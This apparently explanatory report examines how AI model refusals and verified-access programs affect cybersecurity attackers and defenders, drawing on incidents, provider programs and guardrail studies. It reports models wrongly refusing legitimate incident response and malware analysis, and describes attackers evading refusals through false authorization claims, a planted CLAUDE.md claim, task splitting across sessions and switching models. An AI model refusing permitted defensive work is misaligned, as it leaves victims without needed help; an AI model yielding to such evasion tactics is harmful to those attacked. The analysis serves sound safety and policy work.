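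Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises security teams to plan for blocked requests when they choose their investigation tools. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that American safeguards would push customers towards Chinese competitors.

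### OpenCode

OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent, so its staff presumably knew how to work with AI models. In October 2026 attackers broke into an older system, affecting 1.4% of users of its online platform, where some customers stored the keys they used to pay for AI services. Several users reported charges of more than $1,000.

Co-founder Dax Raad gave the fullest account of the refusals on X. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, says that the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours and that the team ran defensive agents around the clock. The models the team used for analysis helped for a while, then stopped when the malicious code they were examining triggered safety filters. Raad called this "a bit frustrating".

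The team later joined Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI program that gives vetted users models less likely to refuse defensive work, and Raad said this improved the investigation. The summary omits which models refused and how long the team went without help. It also doesn't link the refusals to the stolen keys, so the breach might have been just as bad if no model had refused.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, put it more strongly than either company, writing that in both incidents "the guardrails backfired". That would be fair if the safeguards had helped these attackers more than they hindered others, but two incidents can't show this, because nobody can list the attacks that the same filters stopped that month.

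### Why defenders can look more dangerous than attackers

Claude's filters also blocked researchers at OALABS several times while they were studying the logs from the hijacked server. There were too many sessions to read by hand, so the researchers were having Claude build a program to sort through them. The attacker had been blocked only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions.

The blocks don't show that Claude's filters were stricter with the researchers than with the criminal. OALABS doesn't say how many requests it made or which version of Claude it used, and a newer version could have had stricter filters. OALABS also finished the program despite the blocks.

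An investigator might trigger filters more often than the attacker because the investigator has to show the model the evidence, which can mean pasting in hours of malicious commands at once. The attacker typed vague goals and let the agent work out the commands step by step. A filter that looks for attack material will therefore find much more of it in the investigator's request. Hugging Face and OpenCode both had problems when they submitted the attackers' code.

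In an editor's note to the OALABS report, a reverse engineer, Sergei, argues against making models refuse more. He has often had to work around mistaken blocks, and expects that stricter rules would burden legitimate testers while attackers moved to less restricted models such as Kimi. He also doubts that even people can reliably tell an authorized test from a real attack, a point the report itself also makes.

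That argument is strong for the early stages of an attack but weaker for later requests. For instance, an agent could refuse to estimate a ransom for stolen data without obstructing any ordinary test. OALABS did not try to repeat the attacks with Kimi, so the claim that it would have worked is an informed guess.

### Are the costs worth bearing?

The argument for accepting some harm to defenders is that novice attackers need the agent more than professional defenders do. If a model refuses to analyse malware, a professional can usually do it by hand, though it takes some hours longer. But a novice who can't get a model to write an attack may have no other way to carry it out.

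There is some evidence that AI gives attackers skills they would otherwise lack. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says that the attackers it studied ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Axios reports that hackers of every skill level were using AI to develop attacks and find weaknesses. If AI supplied most of the skill, withholding that help should matter a great deal. But these are also examples of AI companies failing to withhold it, and a refusal that an attacker can get around in two messages doesn't justify much of a burden on anyone else.

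The argument also assumes that a novice who is refused can't switch to another model. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026), a software company's summary of research by Unit 42, describes an attacker who tried Claude Code and Codex before choosing DeepSeek, a model with downloadable weights. Claude Code and Codex refused to take part, so the attacker used them only for peripheral tasks. The attacker then gave the DeepSeek agent a single command and let it find targets, research their flaws, obtain attack code and run it.

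This case can be cited both for and against refusals. The refusals worked in that two leading coding agents did not carry out the attacks. But the attacks went ahead, apparently with little human effort, so the refusals may not have protected the targets at all. They might have helped if DeepSeek was noticeably worse at them. Hyrax's headline figure of 460 attacks doesn't show whether it was, since an attempted attack can fail.

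Bianco thinks security teams have less reason to put up with refusals than they used to. Until recently, the leading models were much better than the alternatives. Now models with downloadable weights have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest commercial ones, such as Fable, have tighter safeguards. Bianco calls the resulting friction a "safety penalty" and says attackers avoid it entirely because they can choose a model that won't refuse.

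The last part is overstated. Bianco's own colleagues at Talos found that attackers mostly used commercial models, and some spent a long time arguing with them. That lost time is a small penalty. Stricter refusals would drive many attackers to other models if they stayed with commercial ones because false claims worked so well, but would hurt them if they stayed because the alternatives were harder to set up or less capable. The dispute depends on which reason is more common, and nobody has good evidence on that.

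Downloadable models that are good enough for attackers are also good enough for defenders, as Hugging Face showed. Refusals therefore hinder an organization less if it has the hardware and staff to run its own model. Bianco points out that most organizations have neither the expertise nor the time to switch to one in the middle of an incident. Refusals therefore hinder small security teams most, and these teams are also the least able to do the work by hand.

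Refusals differ in how much they protect people and how much they hinder legitimate work. The attacker on the hijacked server usually got around the agents' objections, but BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports one exception. Claude would not help him steal data from the accounts of an individual and their family, however much he insisted that the work was authorized, because authorized tests don't target specific people. That refusal protected someone and would rarely inconvenience a real tester. Blocking a company that submits the log of its own break-in is nearly the opposite case, because the victim urgently needs the help and the attacker has much less reason to ask for a reconstruction of the attack.

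## Can checks on users and actions do what refusals cannot?

A model deciding whether to refuse a request usually has to rely on what the user has told it. A provider can also check who the user is before granting access, inspect the agent's actions as it works, or review an account's activity afterwards. OpenAI's figures show that approved users can get a model to do far more, but there is little evidence on how well the approval process keeps attackers out. In tests, checks on each action caught some of the harmful tasks that refusals had missed.

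### What a provider checks

Under verified access, a provider refuses fewer requests from users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of what it allows | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
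| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a weakness is real | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence that it does red-team work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report, and run background checks on its testers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

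Approval does not remove every limit. Anthropic still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and warns that approved users may run into mistaken refusals. By default, the program covers only work on the organization's own systems and independent bug bounty research, so a security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for its clients. This narrow scope should make misuse easier to notice, because a company approved to test its own software has little reason to probe someone else's.

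Approved users also accept closer monitoring in exchange for access, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic normally keeps their data, has people review automated safety flags, and can narrow or withdraw access. But some organizations are exempt from data retention, so Anthropic can't review every user's past conversations.

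### Daybreak and GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained for security work. When the tiers launched in August 2026, the newest of these was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models completed a set of advanced requests, including bypassing a login and gaining more control over a system than an account should have.

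| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters from Sol raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused almost everything. The large increase came from training a different model. For this kind of work, verifying testers helps little if the provider then gives them a model that still refuses.

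The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. OpenCode found that joining Blue improved its investigation of the October break-in. The figures also measure how often the models complied with the prompts, not how many of those prompts a legitimate tester would send. A model that completes 95% of such requests offers little protection of its own if the wrong person gets access, so protection depends almost entirely on the approval process and the monitoring.

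GPT-5.6-Cyber is more willing than Sol but not always more skilled. It was better at turning known weaknesses into working exploits, but worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. On a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol did best. Jared Atkinson is chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company that had early access as an OpenAI partner. He said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed after weeks of intermittent effort.

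Three days earlier, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, over its hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* explains that both decisions followed the same policy, despite the odd timing. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, but judged GPT-5.6-Cyber to be below it. OpenAI uses that threshold to assess what a model can do, and Daybreak to decide who may use it.

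### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced this arrangement in June, when Mythos went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) continued it in November, by which time access to Mythos was much wider. An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2.

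Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a model, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards lower performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

*Permission Denied* (2026) reported similar interruptions while testing whether coding agents respect access rules. The interruption that most often ended a run was a cybersecurity block on Claude Opus 5. The block's message mentioned the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic says developers don't need to join for everyday secure programming. These results suggest that some developers might have to join or accept occasional blocks on harmless work.

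### How good do the checks need to be?

Verification could allow a provider to give full help without giving it to everyone. With *m* as the malicious share of requests, and *B* and *H* as the benefit and harm of full help, as before, full help does more good than harm when

*m* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

With the invented values used earlier, *B* = 1 and *H* = 100, the limit is about 1%. If verification cuts the malicious share from the earlier 2% to 0.1%, full help gains about 0.9 units per request, compared with about 0.6 for the careful alternative, so the provider no longer needs to offer well-checked users a weaker substitute.

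A more dangerous model needs stricter checks. If the harm were 1,000 units, the malicious share would have to stay below about 0.1%. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from people who want to develop exploits than from people who analyse malware.

The share is measured in requests rather than people, which can matter because one dishonest member who runs a coding agent day and night could send more requests than hundreds of honest members. Neither company seems to have published how many approved users have misused their access, so outsiders can't tell whether either program meets its limit.

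### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

Stolen access could defeat verification altogether, because the provider would have checked the owner rather than the thief. The stolen Claude installations in the hijacked-server case make this a realistic concern.

Both companies have tightened their login rules. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier. Red Team Access also requires organization-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network connections. These rules should make a stolen password or an old key much less useful to a thief.

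Checks on users are less effective against a verified user with bad intentions. The suspected extortionist who claimed to have earned real bug bounties could have submitted a convincing application. A dishonest in-house team could also falsely give Anthropic the required assurance that someone approves each test. Still, a verified user has given the provider their name and often their employer's, so an attack is much riskier for them than for an anonymous user.

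### Small defenders

The paperwork is easiest for large organizations. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent evidence of client work. Individuals can't get this tier, however skilled they are.

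Anthropic also considers the legal environment where an applicant is located, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some honest defenders may therefore be turned down for reasons they can't change.

Delays could be just as serious. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team reviews are currently taking longer because of demand. Even two days is a long time during a break-in. A team that applies before an emergency avoids this problem, but small teams are less likely to have someone responsible for planning ahead.

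The companies have tried to help defenders who don't qualify or don't apply. Anthropic (2026) offers free, regular security scans by its strongest models to open-source projects. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into products and services, according to The Next Web, so a small business may benefit without applying.

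These replies are useful, but they mostly help with finding and fixing flaws in advance. They would not have helped Hugging Face read its attacker's log, for example. A small company in the same position would still need prior approval, a supplier that has it, or a model of its own.

### Models that need no permission

Verification can't keep attackers from using downloadable models, and it may push defenders towards those models too. When the US government restricted Fable 5, around 100 security researchers made a related argument in an open letter, which The Next Web describes. They wrote that the restriction took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

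OpenAI argues that defenders should get the strongest models first because they have a narrowing window to prepare before attackers use AI at scale. This argument implies that attackers will eventually have similar tools. The Next Web calls the strategy a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet, since nobody can prove that the window closed at the right moment.

This approach has at least led to some repairs. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown weaknesses in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google, which has issued a fix. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. These discoveries protect people only once maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates.

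Verification therefore protects people more when restricted models are further ahead of downloadable ones. If attackers can get an equally good model six months later, restricting access gives defenders six months to find and fix the flaws it would have exposed. If a downloadable model is already good enough for the attack, as DeepSeek apparently was for the attacker that Unit 42 described, restricting a better one does very little to prevent that attack.

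### Checking each step

An agent can also examine what a task would do, regardless of who asked for it, which should help when a request's wording conceals its purpose. For example, people make backups by copying a folder, compressing it and sending it to another computer, but thieves can steal data the same way. Each step looks routine, and only the combination and the destination suggest a problem.

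In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) tested this with about 2,200 requests. They divided cybersecurity into many subjects and generated technical requests for each one that would cause harm if carried out, with the harm left unstated. A group of AI judges checked that the harm was real and unstated. They then gave the requests to nine agents running in OpenHands, an open-source agent harness.

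The researchers compared prompt-only refusal, where the agent had to recognize the danger from the request, with a guardrail that checked each step as the agent worked. The guardrail detected significantly more harmful tasks but still missed a "non-trivial fraction". Performance also varied widely between subjects, so an agent that did well on one type of attack could do badly on another.

They also tried a dry run, which needs fewer resources than the guardrail. Before acting, the model predicts its sequence of actions and their likely consequences. This achieved a meaningful part of the improvement that the guardrail did, which suggests that some failures happen because the model doesn't predict the consequences of a task, even though it could. A dry run can also stop a task before the agent starts it, whereas the objections in the attackers' logs came late.

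Xu and colleagues' abstract describes these gains without percentages, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement the dry run recovers. A request may also have a legitimate purpose without stating it. If a safeguard catches more hidden attacks by treating technical work in general as suspect, it will also refuse more requests from penetration testers.

CAPER, the method in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection, examines the effects, and undoes them if it blocks the command. This should be more reliable than asking a model to guess what a command will do, at least for damage to the user's own files. It is less suited to detecting attacks on other people's systems, because the container can't reach them. *Shall We Approve?* says that CAPER reduces harm but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends adding human review when the stakes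 are high.

Predicting or observing a command's effects cannot show whether the target's owner has agreed. Checks on actions therefore help most when the consequences would be unacceptable no matter who asked, such as the destruction of a company's backups.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

A company that uses someone else's model can't retrain it, but it can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a guide to attacks, at most 10,000 characters long, to an agent's system prompt. An AI model writes the guide beforehand, either from known attacks or from cases where an undefended agent went wrong. The guide stays in the prompt throughout the session, so it can influence every step without a second model checking each one.

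They tested six models on the RedCode benchmark. They used half of the cases as material for the guides and the other half to test them. The table gives averages for guides based on known attacks. Another AI model judged the severity of the malware.

| Defence | Harmful actions that succeeded | Malware severity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 (a separate AI filter) | 42.7% | 1.40 |
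| One guide to all threats | 43.6% | 0.58 |
| One guide per group of threats | 36.2% | Not tested |
| One guide per threat | 14.5% | 0.42 |

The most specific guides worked much better, but the company has to know in advance which threat to expect. That may be possible for an agent with one narrow job. A general coding agent would need the guide to all threats, and with that guide more than two-fifths of harmful actions still succeeded. Part of the problem was how the AI model combined the material. When Wu and colleagues instead pasted several specific guides together and cut the result to the same length, the success rate of harmful actions for groups of threats fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

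Not all of the improvement came from refusals. With the guide to all threats, the average refusal rate for harmful actions rose from 11.5% to only 28.1%. In a version based on past failures, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.1% of these requests, but 92.5% of its attempts failed. An agent that fails because it has become less capable may also fail at legitimate tasks.

The test of honest work could not detect that problem because Wu and colleagues did not check whether the agents could finish their tasks. They gave the models descriptions of 731 ordinary programming tasks and counted refusals on safety grounds. The average refusal rate was only 0.14%, but it reached 16.3% in the worst combination of model and guide. That guide came from past failures, which tend to produce broader warning signs that harmless tasks can share.

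Even the low average is weak evidence about security professionals, because the tasks were ordinary software engineering. A guide that requires an agent to refuse particular attack techniques will probably obstruct people whose job is to use them. Such a guide would make more sense for a company whose agents only build websites than for a penetration testing firm.

The results also assume that the user can't change the system prompt. That assumption suits an agent that a company runs for its staff or customers, but the guides offer less protection against people who install and configure an agent themselves, as many of the attackers in the recovered logs did. When Wu and colleagues disguised the harmful requests with a role or a hypothetical scenario, the guides still limited malware, but the general guide became less effective than Llama Guard 3 at preventing harmful actions.

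SkillShield also tells the agent to refuse harmful requests completely rather than offer a safer version, on the grounds that even a sanitized command can demonstrate a dangerous capability. *AgentGuard* (2026), by contrast, gives agents 100 multi-step tasks, each containing one unsafe or faulty step, and accepts either a refusal or a safe substitute for an unsafe step. The agent must also finish the remaining legitimate work. This is a better test of helpfulness than counting refusals, because an agent can refuse one dangerous command and still complete the rest of the task. However, the reviewers could often tell which agents had the extra safety instructions, which may have influenced their scores.

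### Reviewing whole sessions and banning accounts

Some misuse becomes clear only when someone looks at many requests together. In some projects in the Talos logs, no individual request appeared harmful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found that models from mid-2025 rarely refused attacks suited to novices when the requests came one step at a time. A review of only the current session would miss some of these cases, so it has to cover the account's activity across sessions.

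The provider needs stored conversations to do this, so Anthropic normally requires data retention for verified access. People who handle sensitive client data may reasonably object. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this option isn't generally available yet.

Bans have often come only after the attackers had found victims, as in the Chinese espionage campaign and the Mexican breaches. Faster bans could spare many victims. The extortionist who stored a false claim in a CLAUDE.md file may have reached 17 organizations in a month. At a steady pace, a ban after three days would have spared about 15 of them, provided the attacker didn't continue with another account or model. A refusal can come sooner, but it stops only one request, while a ban also stops requests from the same account that would have looked harmless.

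Totals of banned accounts don't measure how well bans work, because they include every kind of violation and don't show how many banned users came back. Even failing an identity check can lead to a ban, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

A ban should be harder for a verified user to escape. Someone who loses an anonymous account may need only a new email address, but a verified tester would have to pass another check of their passport or company registration. They might also have to explain to their employer why the whole team has lost access.
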